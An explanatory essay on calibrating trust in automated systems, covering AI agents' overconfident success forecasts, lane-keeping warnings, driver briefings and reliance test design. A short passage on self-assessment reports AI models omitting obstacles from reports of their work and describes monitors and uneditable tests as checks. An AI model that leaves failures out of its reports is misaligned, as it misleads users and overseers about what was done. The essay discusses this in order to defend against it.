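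*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour et al., 2026) collected agents' estimates of the chance of success before, during and after the work. The agents were overconfident at all three stages, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Agents have improved greatly since these tests, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

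Overconfidence matters most when the agent decides for itself which tasks to accept. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. Suppose a success earns £1 and a failure costs £1. An agent that expects to succeed 77% of the time should accept the task, since it would earn 54p on average. If it succeeds only 22% of the time, it will lose 56p on average. Better decision rules would not help, because the error is in the forecast.

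### When the system's own report is unreliable

The most serious objection to self-assessment is that it depends on the system reporting honestly. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

Leaving obstacles out of a report on finished work can also make later forecasts inaccurate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 70 and gets stuck on 30. If its reports leave out the obstacle in 12 of those 30, and the user counts those 12 as finished, the user will record 82 successes. A forecast of 82% for the next task would then look perfectly calibrated, although the true success rate is 70%.

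Robots that use simulation to forecast their performance can mislead people even when they report everything they find. Israelsen and colleagues note that most of the data behind a forecast come from the system's own model of the task, so a system with a poor model may also be poor at detecting its weakness. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill overestimate their ability.

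One remedy is to log every forecast before the task starts and compare it with an outcome that the system did not record. This could be the customer's receipt for a delivery, or the results of tests that a coding agent cannot edit. If tasks with a forecast of 90% succeed only 60% of the time, the user can treat "90%" as 60% until the maker corrects the system.

Measuring how often a system succeeds takes a fair number of tasks. A system that succeeds 90% of the time will still complete eight or fewer of its next ten tasks about a quarter of the time, so ten results show very little. It would complete 80 or fewer of its next hundred well under 1% of the time. A major software update may change the success rate, in which case the old record no longer applies.

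The log should also show whether tasks with high forecasts succeed more often than tasks with low ones, because forecasts can match the average success rate without being useful. In the search-and-rescue experiment, the random confidence figures averaged 70%, the same as the robot's accuracy, but they did not help anyone decide which recommendations to accept. The log will contain no outcomes for tasks that users cancelled because of a low forecast, so the maker could run some of those tasks in simulation or under close supervision to find out whether the forecasts are too low.

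Another remedy is a separate monitor, a second model trained to judge whether a robot's assessment of itself is correct. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) tested one on a simulated navigation task and a robot arm. It corrected the robot's confidence figures about as well as standard methods did. It was also very good at telling right assessments from wrong ones, even when the robot's own confidence figures were much worse at separating success from failure.

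For a language-model agent, the monitor's instructions can affect calibration. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates when they asked the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the work was correct.

A monitor should have direct access to evidence such as error messages, file records and test results, because if it reads only the agent's summary, it will miss whatever the summary leaves out. If the log shows that a file failed to open and the agent's report omits this, the monitor can alert the user and mark the task as unconfirmed. Monitors also make mistakes, so the maker has to measure their misses and false alarms, as with any other warning.

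## Teaching users the signals and keeping them believed

An accurate warning doesn't help a user who never learnt what it means or has stopped believing it. Suppose that in September Maria buys a second-hand car with the lane-keeping system from the earlier examples, which has a start-up check and a "Lane lines unclear" warning. She drives it through the winter, and in March the maker updates the software.

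### The first briefing

Many drivers never get a briefing. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports on a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 truck drivers about their assistance systems. About 32% had received no instruction, and another 45% had relied on informal tips from colleagues. Private buyers can easily miss out too. AAA Foundation's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) notes that most passenger vehicles sold in the United States are used, so a briefing given only when the car is new would not reach a later buyer like Maria. The car itself should give the briefing, and offer it again to anyone who borrows or rents the car.

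By then, advertising may already have shaped what she expects. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey of over 1,000 transport specialists. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what driver assistance can do, and 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of these systems as the leading cause of safety problems. A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which collected opinions rather than crash statistics.

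Telling people about a system's limits has less effect than designers might hope. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested five briefings on 418 members of the UK public. Each participant saw 15 pictures of skin marks, with a program's estimate of the chance that each was melanoma, a serious skin cancer. A second score showed how closely the picture resembled the program's training data. Participants rated how much they trusted each estimate.

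One group saw no examples beforehand. A second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learnt that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot. Only the fifth group's briefing made a reliable difference compared with no examples, and it affected ratings of individual pictures but not overall trust in the program. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference.

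Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing. On average, the set of pictures accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's ratings and the program's performance, and the briefing for another 3%. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. The program did better on some sets than others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given every picture the same rating. The sets accounted for about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the briefing for about 5%. Participants never found out which predictions were right, which may be why the experimenters saw no sign that calibration improved with practice.

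Maria's briefing should connect each limit to something she will see on the road, such as "The car may lose its lane when snow covers the lines," because a general statement that the system has limitations won't help her judge a particular road. Three or four limits are probably enough for the first day, starting with common ones and any that the car cannot detect. The briefing should also play the real warning and explain that a blank dashboard means only that the car has not detected a problem.

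### The first weeks

Trust tends to rise while nothing goes wrong. In a driving-simulator experiment, 15 people rode in an automated car on a motorway, and their trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale as the car overtook other vehicles seven times. For another 16 people, the car malfunctioned halfway through, and it signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Both groups also received two takeover requests.

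A second experiment, with 47 people, left out the takeover requests. Some drivers learnt in advance that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they practised a malfunction and the stop that followed. The table shows average trust around each event.

| Event | Before | Just after | After more automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
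| Second takeover request | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, with explanation and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust recovered quickly after the first takeover request and after the malfunctions. It had not recovered from the second takeover request by the end of the experiment, though it was measured only once more.

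The prior information seems to have reduced the drop in trust. Drivers in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, but without learning its cause, and their trust still fell by about 0.6 points. This suggests that the explanation helped and that practice alone was not enough. The evidence is weak, however, because the groups in the last two rows had only 11 and 12 people, and the experimenters tested for a drop within each group but did not directly compare the drops.

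Steady trust may also be poorly calibrated. Hearing about the glare problem did not significantly lower drivers' trust before the main drive. Trust ratings alone don't show whether drivers were already allowing for occasional failures or whether the explanation led them to excuse a failure that should have made them more careful.

These failures were mild, since the car always stopped safely. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants went through a simulated 28-day jungle trip while a robot fed their pet. Their trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 to 7.2 in the first week and to 7.8 by the third, then fell to 3.4 when the robot malfunctioned in the fourth. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* tested signals that automated vehicles show to pedestrians. Trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 while the signals were correct, then fell to 4.04, below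 its starting level, once some were wrong. Both experiments last measured trust after the failures, so they don't show whether a further period of good performance would have restored it.

Maria's trust may therefore rise fastest while she has seen little of what the car does badly. If her first weeks of driving are all dry and sunny, the car could show a reminder, before she switches on lane keeping, that she has not yet driven it at night or in rain.

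### A bad start

Trust can be hard to rebuild if a system performs badly at first. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked 98 people to judge whether pictures contained more blue or more orange. An automated aid recommended an answer, and people had good reason to use it because the split was 51 to 49 and each picture appeared for only 1.2 seconds. For one group, the aid was right 50% of the time in the first 50 pictures and improved by 10 percentage points every 50 pictures until it was always right. For the other group, it started at 100% and fell to 50%. Participants saw 300 pictures and rated their trust after every ten.

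Trust fell steadily even in the group whose aid was improving from a 50% start, as it did in the other group. Their own answers became more accurate over the same period, which suggests that they were still using the aid's advice. The 50% start was an extreme case, since an aid that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss. In a second experiment, a new group used an aid that started at 70% accuracy and reached 100% by the fourth block of pictures. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

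Participants received no feedback, so they may not have noticed the improvement. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the task with 80 people who saw the right answer after every picture. Those who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust followed the changes in reliability.

A bad start does not always have this effect. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. Trust was about the same in both groups and stayed level, but participants became more willing to switch to the aid's answer as its reliability rose and less willing as it fell. The change was too small to be significant in either group alone. All these experiments come from the same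 laboratory and use nearly the same task, so they are better evidence that first impressions can last than of how long they would last in a car.

Even so, a maker should be wary of releasing a poor warning and relying on updates to fix it. Suppose it launches with setting A from the threshold example, whose warnings drivers heed only half the time, and later switches to the more accurate setting B. Drivers who judge the new warning on its merits would be protected in 72 of 100 problem stretches. Drivers who still heed only half of the warnings out of habit would be protected in 40, fewer than the 48 under A, so the switch would make them less safe until they learnt to believe the new warning.

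The maker could instead run the warning silently at first. The car would record when it would have warned the driver, and the maker would switch the warning on once enough of those silent warnings proved correct. Drivers would have no warning in the meantime, so for a serious hazard the maker should also disable lane keeping in the conditions the warning covers. Rittenberg and colleagues' suggested target of about 70% reliability at launch is a poor guide for a warning about rare problems, for the reasons given earlier.

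### Four months later

*Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured drivers' trust before, during and after simulated drives with takeover requests, and again four months later. Trust rose during the drives and later dropped, but after four months it was still higher than before the experiment. Drivers also trusted the system more when a request to monitor the road preceded the takeover request than when the takeover request came alone.

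The participants presumably could not use the simulated car between sessions, so the drop may reflect fading memory more than experience. The result therefore applies poorly to Maria's daily commute but reasonably well to a limit she rarely encounters, such as snow. She learned about that limit in September and may not see snow until January. A one-line reminder on the first morning with snow in the forecast would take her a few seconds to read and would reach her when she could use it.

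### Warnings that users stop noticing

People respond less and less to a sight or sound they meet repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Unlike the "cry wolf" effect, it can happen even when every warning is true. If a lane warning correctly comes on at the same worn stretch of road every morning, a driver who commutes that way may hardly notice it after a few months.

Surveys are a weak test of habituation because drivers cannot report warnings they did not notice, but they do show a lot of annoyance. In the German truck survey, 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying. People can also miss a gradual change in a system they use constantly. When the aid's accuracy declined from 100% to 50% in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, participants saw the mistakes as they happened, yet their trust stayed level and their own accuracy fell with the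 aid's. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as complacency.

One remedy is to repeat the warning less. If Maria already has her hands on the wheel at the worn stretch, the car could show the symbol without the beep. But she may be holding the wheel without steering, as many of Hopkins's drivers did, so the sound should return if the car drifts.

Practice with real failures could also help, because drivers have to respond to the warning instead of just recognising it. The second simulator experiment supports combining practice with an explanation, but it measured trust within a single session, so it cannot show how long any benefit lasts. The failures should vary, since a driver who has practised only for missing lane lines may be slow to respond when the camera fails. At least one failure should come without a warning, because drivers also need to catch problems the car does not detect.

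This kind of training needs an instructor and either a simulator or a closed track, which a haulage company might pay for but most private drivers would not. A cheaper version could run on the car's screen while the car is parked. Maria would see a short road scene, hear the warning and turn the wheel far enough to take control, though she would not feel how the moving car responds. In either version, she should learn how rare such failures are, because a session full of them could leave her trusting the car too little.

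### Checks run by rote

On every flight, airline crews go through checklists, typically with one pilot reading out each item and the other checking the control and answering. NASA researchers who watched crews from inside the cockpit have described how repetition weakens this check. A pilot who has given the same answer hundreds of times may give it from memory, or may look at the control and see the setting they expect. Either way, the checklist sounds complete to anyone listening. Interruptions and delays also make it easier to leave items out, as the Spanair crew did.

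Maria's start-up check could have the same problem. At two trips a day, she will have seen "No equipment faults found" about 360 times by March. If "Camera heater fault" appears one morning in the same place and colour, she may well dismiss it before reading it.

A check is harder to pass by habit if the user has to give an answer and the right answer changes. When snow is forecast 40 kilometres into the route, the car could ask Maria to select the point on the map where she will have to steer. An "OK" button would not work as well, because the right response is always the same. Ventura and colleagues cite experiments in which people had to commit to their own judgement before seeing an AI system's advice. This reduced overreliance and could also improve how well the person and machine performed together. Those experiments concerned advice on decisions, so they only indirectly support requiring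 answers in start-up checks.

Start-up questions take drivers' time and patience. A five-second question twice a day adds up to about an hour a year, and drivers questioned at every start would soon answer out of habit. The car should therefore prompt them only when the result differs from the usual one, and should run every test it can without their help.

### Warnings that users switch off

In the German survey, 59% of truck drivers did not use their assistance systems continuously, and nearly one in five often switched them off. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) gives a similar figure for drivers in its headline. Among the truck drivers, 56% turned off lane keeping assistance but only 5% turned off emergency braking, possibly because lane keeping intervenes many times a day and emergency braking hardly ever does.

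ETSC largely blames poor training for drivers switching off their systems, but the published figures do not show whether drivers without a briefing switched them off more often. The council's president also holds manufacturers partly responsible and asks for fewer false alarms and standard symbols. Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports that false alarms reduce acceptance and that only 35% of drivers are very satisfied with their systems.

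Forcing every warning to stay on would probably be unpopular. Two-thirds of the 500 Austrian drivers surveyed in AutoScout24's *Assistenzsysteme bei Fahrzeugen geliebt oder gehasst?* (2026) want to decide for themselves whether assistance systems are permanently active. A compromise is to let Maria mute the sound of a less urgent warning for one trip while its symbol still works. Lane keeping should not run with the takeover request switched off, just as it should not start with a broken warning light.

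Explaining a false alarm afterwards might persuade some drivers to leave the warning on. Once Maria has parked, the screen could show "17:40, lane warning. Low sun hid the lines for two seconds." A single failure may lower trust more than a single success raises it. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, people worked with a robot over five steps. Trust in a reliable robot rose significantly only between the first and second steps, while trust in an unreliable one fell significantly at most of the steps. The simulator experiment suggests that knowing the cause of a failure can limit the loss of trust, but its drivers learnt the cause in advance, so we can only infer that explaining it afterwards would also help.

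The car also has to detect afterwards that the alarm was false, since it could not do so when it gave the warning. Later images showing clear lane lines would be reasonable evidence, but Maria ignoring the warning would not. Explaining false alarms can also do harm if it makes a bad detector seem excusable. When five warnings in six are false, the maker should fix the detector, and drivers are right to be sceptical until it does.

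### After a software update

Suppose the old software warned Maria as soon as snow hid one lane line, and the March update warns her only when both are hidden. Over the winter, she learnt that a blank dashboard meant the car could detect both lines. After the update, it means only that the car can detect at least one, so her understanding of a blank dashboard is now wrong, even though the car may be more capable than before.

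She is unlikely to work this out quickly from experience. If she gets one warning every two weeks, she will need 20 weeks to see ten. She may also make up her mind long before then. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that participants in a virtual-reality experiment judged a simulated robot's reliability before they had enough evidence to do so.

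When an update changes a limit of lane keeping, the maker should tell the driver directly. At the first start after the update, lane keeping could stay off until the driver has seen the old and new limits side by side and been told what to do differently. A question such as "Snow covers one line. Will the car warn you?" would show whether the driver has understood. Everyone who drives the car needs the same message, so the car should keep a record for each driver and show the message to anyone it doesn't recognise. This retraining is a reasonable precaution, but none of the experiments described here has tested it.

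Each briefing would take perhaps a minute, which is acceptable twice a year but not every fortnight. Most updates change nothing a driver needs to know about, and these should install without a briefing. The maker can find the changes that matter by comparing each new version with its list of the system's limits. It could hold back the non-urgent ones and release them together, ideally in the autumn, before the first snow.

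## Testing whether the signals improve trust and reliance

After designing the warnings, start-up check and briefings, a maker still has to test whether they change what people do. Drivers should rely on the system often when it can do the task and seldom when it cannot, so the test has to measure reliance in both situations. Higher trust is the wrong goal, because driving becomes more dangerous if trust rises on roads the car cannot handle.

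### Three designs in 200 trials

Suppose drivers cover 200 stretches of simulated road. The system can handle 160 of them and would fail on the other 40. On each stretch, the driver either lets the car steer or takes over. Some drivers get no signals, some get a warning that comes on mostly when the system is about to fail, and others see only a permanent message that the system may fail, which makes them wary on every stretch.

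| | No signals | Informative warning | Permanent caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied when the system was able (of 160) | 150 | 144 | 120 |
| Relied when it was unable (of 40) | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Right choices (of 200) | 160 (80%) | 174 (87%) | 140 (70%) |
| Overreliance, as a share of unable trials | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Underreliance, as a share of able trials | 6% | 10% | 25% |

The permanent caution would pass a test that reported only overreliance, because it cuts overreliance from 75% to 50%. That test would omit the 30 extra times that drivers took over when they didn't need to.

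Average trust can be just as misleading, because it can match the car's success rate even when drivers can't tell which stretches the car will handle. Suppose drivers also estimate the chance that the car will cope, and the caution lowers their average estimate from 90% to 80%. If the car copes with 80% of the stretches, their trust looks calibrated, even though they could have answered "80%" on every stretch.

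The d′ measure from the threshold example also works for drivers if we count taking over as detecting a problem. Their d′ was 0.86 with no signals, 1.96 with the informative warning and 0.67 with the caution. The caution made drivers more willing to take over, but no better at recognizing when they needed to.

The caution might still be better than no signals. It prevents 10 cases of overreliance but adds 30 needless takeovers, so it is worth having if a case of overreliance does more than three times as much harm as a needless takeover. The informative warning is better than the caution however harmful each kind of error is, because it leaves fewer of both.

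### Scoring reliance

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers often measure overreliance and underreliance separately, or report only whether a person and machine together outperform the person alone. The paper also notes that a person who agrees with a machine may not have relied on it, since they may have reached the same answer independently.

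One way to measure reliance is to ask the operator for an answer before showing the machine's advice, and for a final answer afterwards. Suppose an operator checks road pictures for potholes with a drone's help. In 20 pictures, the operator is wrong at first and the drone is right. The operator switches to the drone's answer in 15 of them, a relative AI reliance of 75%. In another 10 pictures, the operator is right at first and the drone is wrong. The operator keeps the right answer in 4 of them, a relative self-reliance of 40%. This operator is fairly good at accepting correct advice but poor at rejecting wrong advice.

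The method used to measure reliance changes the result. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three ways of scoring the same answers. The traditional method counts overreliance whenever someone accepts wrong advice, even if their first answer was equally wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, finds that all of these measures are common and that researchers have not settled on a standard set.

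Asking users for one answer before they see the system's advice and another afterward works better for systems that advise than for systems that steer, because a driver cannot take the same bend first alone and then with the car's help. For driving, the maker needs a control group and a separate measurement of how well people handle the same stretches by hand.

A study can define a measure simply and still calculate it incorrectly. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports an experiment for the US nuclear regulator in which 31 novices worked in a simulated control room. It defines dependence as the share of steps in which someone followed the automation's recommendation, but for two of the four kinds of task, its formula counts correct choices, including correct rejections. Two of the recommendations on the 17 checking steps were wrong,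 so someone who accepted all 17 would score 88% for dependence, while someone who rejected only the two wrong ones would score 100%.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

How much people say they trust a system is a poor guide to how much they use it. Patton (2023) collected published correlations between the two in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. The weighted average was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Stated trust therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. If both measures follow bell curves, the more trusting of two people would also be the heavier user only about 55% of the time.

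Trust seemed more strongly linked to monitoring. People who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from three correlations in two experiments, one with 35 people and one with six.

These figures compare different people, whereas a test of a warning measures whether people rely more in one situation than in another. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) therefore also looked at experiments that changed how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use, so a maker that collected only ratings could easily overestimate the change in behaviour.

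*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators. Each did four five-minute trials on a computer, handling four tasks at once: system monitoring, communications, target tracking and resource management. They could hand any task to the automation, on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in technology before the trials and one about this automation after each trial.

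In the table, p is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none really existed.

| Relationship | Result |
|---|---|
| General trust and trust in this automation | 1.38 points higher for each extra point of general trust (p = .047) |
| Either kind of stated trust and time with automation on | None detected (p > .48) |
| Reliability of 70% or 90% and time with automation on | None detected (p > .10) |
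| Time with automation on and task score | 1.06 points higher for each extra 10% of use (p < .001) |
| Time with automation on and perceived workload | None detected (p = .957) |
| Way of starting the automation and time with it on | Stronger effect for own initiative (0.309) than for following a prompt (0.193), both p < .001 |

Aviators' decisions to automate depended much more on the kind of task than on their stated trust. They chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

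Seventeen people are too few to rule out a link as weak as Patton's average of 0.15. The aviators' similar use of the automation at 70% and 90% reliability doesn't show poor calibration either, because someone doing four tasks at once may reasonably accept both levels. Ranes and colleagues measured how much the aviators used the automation, but not whether they used it at the right moments.

Similarly, in the two kinds of task where the nuclear experiment had a sound measure of dependence, no correlation between dependence and trust was statistically significant. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.26.

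Questionnaires can still help explain behaviour. A driver who takes over on a clear road may distrust the car or may simply enjoy driving, and only the driver can say which. But long questionnaires add little. In the skin-cancer experiment described earlier, Ventura and colleagues found that people could hardly distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or likely accuracy. A more useful question might be "On ten roads like this, how many times would the car stay in its lane?", because the maker can compare the answer with test results.

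### Norton and colleagues' metrics

If a design fails its test, the maker has to work out whether the car misjudged itself, the message was unclear or the driver misunderstood it. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues) gives metrics for investigating each possibility. It divides human understanding into perception (receiving the message), comprehension (grasping its meaning) and projection (using it to plan). The last column below applies these metrics to the "Lane lines unclear" warning.

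| Step | Some of the metrics | For the lane warning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Match between confidence and performance, time between predicting a failure and the failure itself | How often the car loses the lane at each confidence level, and how many seconds after the warning |
| Communication | Amount of information, clutter, delay | Number of words and symbols, and time from detection to beep |
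| Perception | Accuracy and completeness of the message received | The driver repeats the message |
| Comprehension | Follow-up questions, time and effort needed to understand | The driver explains what the car cannot see |
| Projection | Accuracy of expectations, changes the person makes | The simulator freezes and the driver predicts what the car will do next |

They also list metrics for how well the robot reads the person's intentions, which matter for systems that adapt to their users.

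The accuracy-rejection curve, a self-assessment metric, suits the delivery truck from the section on forecasts. The curve shows how performance on accepted tasks changes as the system rejects more of the tasks it rates as risky. Suppose the truck would succeed in 80 of 100 deliveries, and it rejects the 20 with the lowest forecast chance of success. If 14 of those would have failed, the truck succeeds in 74 of the remaining 80, or 92.5%. If the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, rejecting 20 deliveries would leave the success rate at about 80%.

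The metrics for understanding can show at which step a warning fails. If 96 of 100 drivers notice it and 90 can explain it, but only 55 take over, clearer wording will not help much. The maker should examine the controls instead, since many of Hopkins's drivers held the wheel without switching off the lane keeping.

Drivers can also understand a message that is false. Norton and colleagues therefore separate how easily people can form an expectation from whether that expectation is right. They describe their metrics as a starting point because researchers have not validated all of them. They also note that people can respond well without understanding every detail. The metrics are better for diagnosing why a design failed than for deciding whether a design passes.

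### A test plan

The following plan is for the lane warning, but most of it would suit other systems.

1. Compare at least three groups: one with no signals, one with a permanent caution and one with the new warning. The caution group shows whether the warning informs drivers or only makes them nervous. If a simpler warning already exists, add a group for that too.

2. Decide what counts as "able" and as "relying". The maker can run the car's software on every stretch without a driver to see where it leaves the lane. Reliance might mean that the driver neither steers nor brakes before a set point. Drivers should also do some of the difficult stretches by hand, because taking over is the right choice only if they would do better than the car.

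3. Include stretches the system can handle, stretches it cannot and some in between. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, describe a planned experiment that could serve as a model. About 100 people will sort shapes with an automated partner that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time. They can change its share of the work at any moment, and they rate their trust every 20 pieces. With three levels, the experimenters can see whether trust and reliance rise in step with ability.

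4. Use a realistic mix of true warnings, false alarms and misses. Setting B in the threshold example gave 80 true warnings, about 50 false alarms and 20 misses. A shorter test could keep those proportions with eight true warnings, five false alarms and two misses. Drivers should get the same briefing as customers, with no extra hints about how often the system fails.

5. Make at least one of the misses a silent failure late in the drive, once drivers have got used to a blank dashboard. Compare their reactions with those of the group that never had a warning. A good warning could make drivers slower to catch the problems it misses.

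6. Test the same people again after several weeks of using the system, without repeating the briefing. Trust and habits change over months, and a warning that is new to drivers may get more attention than it will later.

7. Write down the pass criteria, the number of drivers and the method of analysis before the test begins. For example, the warning might pass if it lowers reliance by at least 20 percentage points when the system is unable and by no more than 5 when it is able. The permanent caution would meet the first criterion, with a fall of 25 points, and fail the second, with a fall of 19. A third criterion might be that drivers with the warning catch silent failures at most 10 points less often than drivers without it.

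Testing the criterion for silent failures requires by far the most drivers. If about half of drivers normally catch such a failure, the maker needs around 400 in each group for a good chance of ruling out a 10-point drop. With 100 in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. Running more trials with the same drivers is a poor substitute for recruiting more, because after the first silent failure they will expect another.

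### Why rare failures make simulator results misleading

Simulated systems fail far more often than real ones because experimenters cannot wait months for a failure. In the nuclear experiment, the automation was wrong in six of 45 steps. The system in the 200-trial example could not handle one stretch in five, compared with the one in a hundred assumed in the threshold section's driving example.

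This difference can reverse a test's result. In the table, the drivers behave as they did in the 200-trial example, and only how often the system is unable to do its task changes.

| Share of right choices | No signals | Informative warning | Permanent caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| System unable on 20% of stretches | 80% | 87% | 70% |
| System unable on 1% of stretches | 93% | 90% | 75% |

At a 1% failure rate, drivers with no signals make the most right choices, because they should rely on the system on nearly every stretch. The informative warning still prevents two-thirds of the overreliance. Per 10,000 stretches, it prevents 50 cases and adds about 370 needless takeovers, so it is worth having if a case of overreliance does at least 7.4 times as much harm as a needless takeover. For the permanent caution, that threshold rises from three times to about 74. The maker should therefore report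 reliance separately for stretches the system can handle and stretches it can't, then combine the results using the failure rate and the harm from each kind of error expected on real roads.

Drivers would also behave differently on the road. Someone who has seen the car fail every few minutes will watch it closely, but someone who has commuted for six months without a problem may not. Simulators therefore probably make people look better at catching silent failures than they are. But some participants may be careless in a simulator because a simulated crash hurts nobody.

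A long, uneventful drive before the first failure makes the test more realistic. The maker should analyse each driver's first failure separately from any later ones. Even if all 60 drivers in a group catch a silent failure, the true share of drivers who would miss it could still be as high as 5%. After release, the maker can check the simulator results against recordings of real drives.

### Is trust the wrong target?

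Benk and Sokol think that researchers apply trust calibration too widely. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in fog with a thunderstorm approaching. An app recommends the left path as the shorter one, which it is. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

The hiker was right to trust the app about distance, but distance was not the main problem. Waiting, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might all have been better. Benk and Sokol distinguish between choosing an option, choosing a way to decide and working out which goals and options matter. Following advice is only one way to decide, and a trust test checks only whether the adviser deserves trust. They add that advice can change what people want.

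*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best reply to this argument, although it came out two years earlier. Its method does not require measuring trust. The paper defines reliance as the probability that someone follows the machine's recommendation, and compares the person's results with those of a perfectly rational person facing the same decision. It then splits the shortfall into the part that comes from relying too much or too little overall and the part that comes from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

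In the 200-trial example, suppose the informative warning came on in 36 of the 40 unable trials and in 8 of the 160 able ones. A driver who followed it perfectly would rely on the car in 156 trials and be right in 188, while the actual drivers relied on it in 154 and were right in 174. Their overall amount of reliance was almost right and accounts for only about 2 of their 14 additional errors. The other 12 came from relying in the wrong trials. Telling these drivers to change how much they trust the car would therefore do little good, but a warning that is easier to notice and understand might help a lot.

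Benk and Sokol object that this method needs known payoffs and a fixed set of options, so it works only after someone has settled what the decision is about. They also admit that judging the process is hard, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

As the opening section explained, Benk and Sokol's objection matters little for lane keeping, so Guo and colleagues' method suits the lane warning. The objection matters more when the start-up check forecasts snow along the route, because the driver can still change the plan. Benk and Sokol's argument suggests several changes to the method for that case, though they don't propose a test themselves.

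| Part of the test | Guo and colleagues | Benk and Sokol |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Rely or take over | Also leave later, change the route, ask for more information or stay at home |
| Standard | Costs fixed beforehand | The driver's own goals, recorded before the decision and checked again afterwards |
| Main result | Loss compared with a perfectly rational driver | Whether the driver considered the important options and chose a sensible way to decide |
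| Use of outcomes | Average over many trials | Assessors judge each decision without knowing how it turned out |

Suppose the car reports that lane keeping is available for the next 40 kilometres, with snow after that, and the driver decides to wait two hours for the snowplough. A test that offered only "rely" or "take over" could not record that choice, or would count it as underreliance, even though waiting may well be the best decision.
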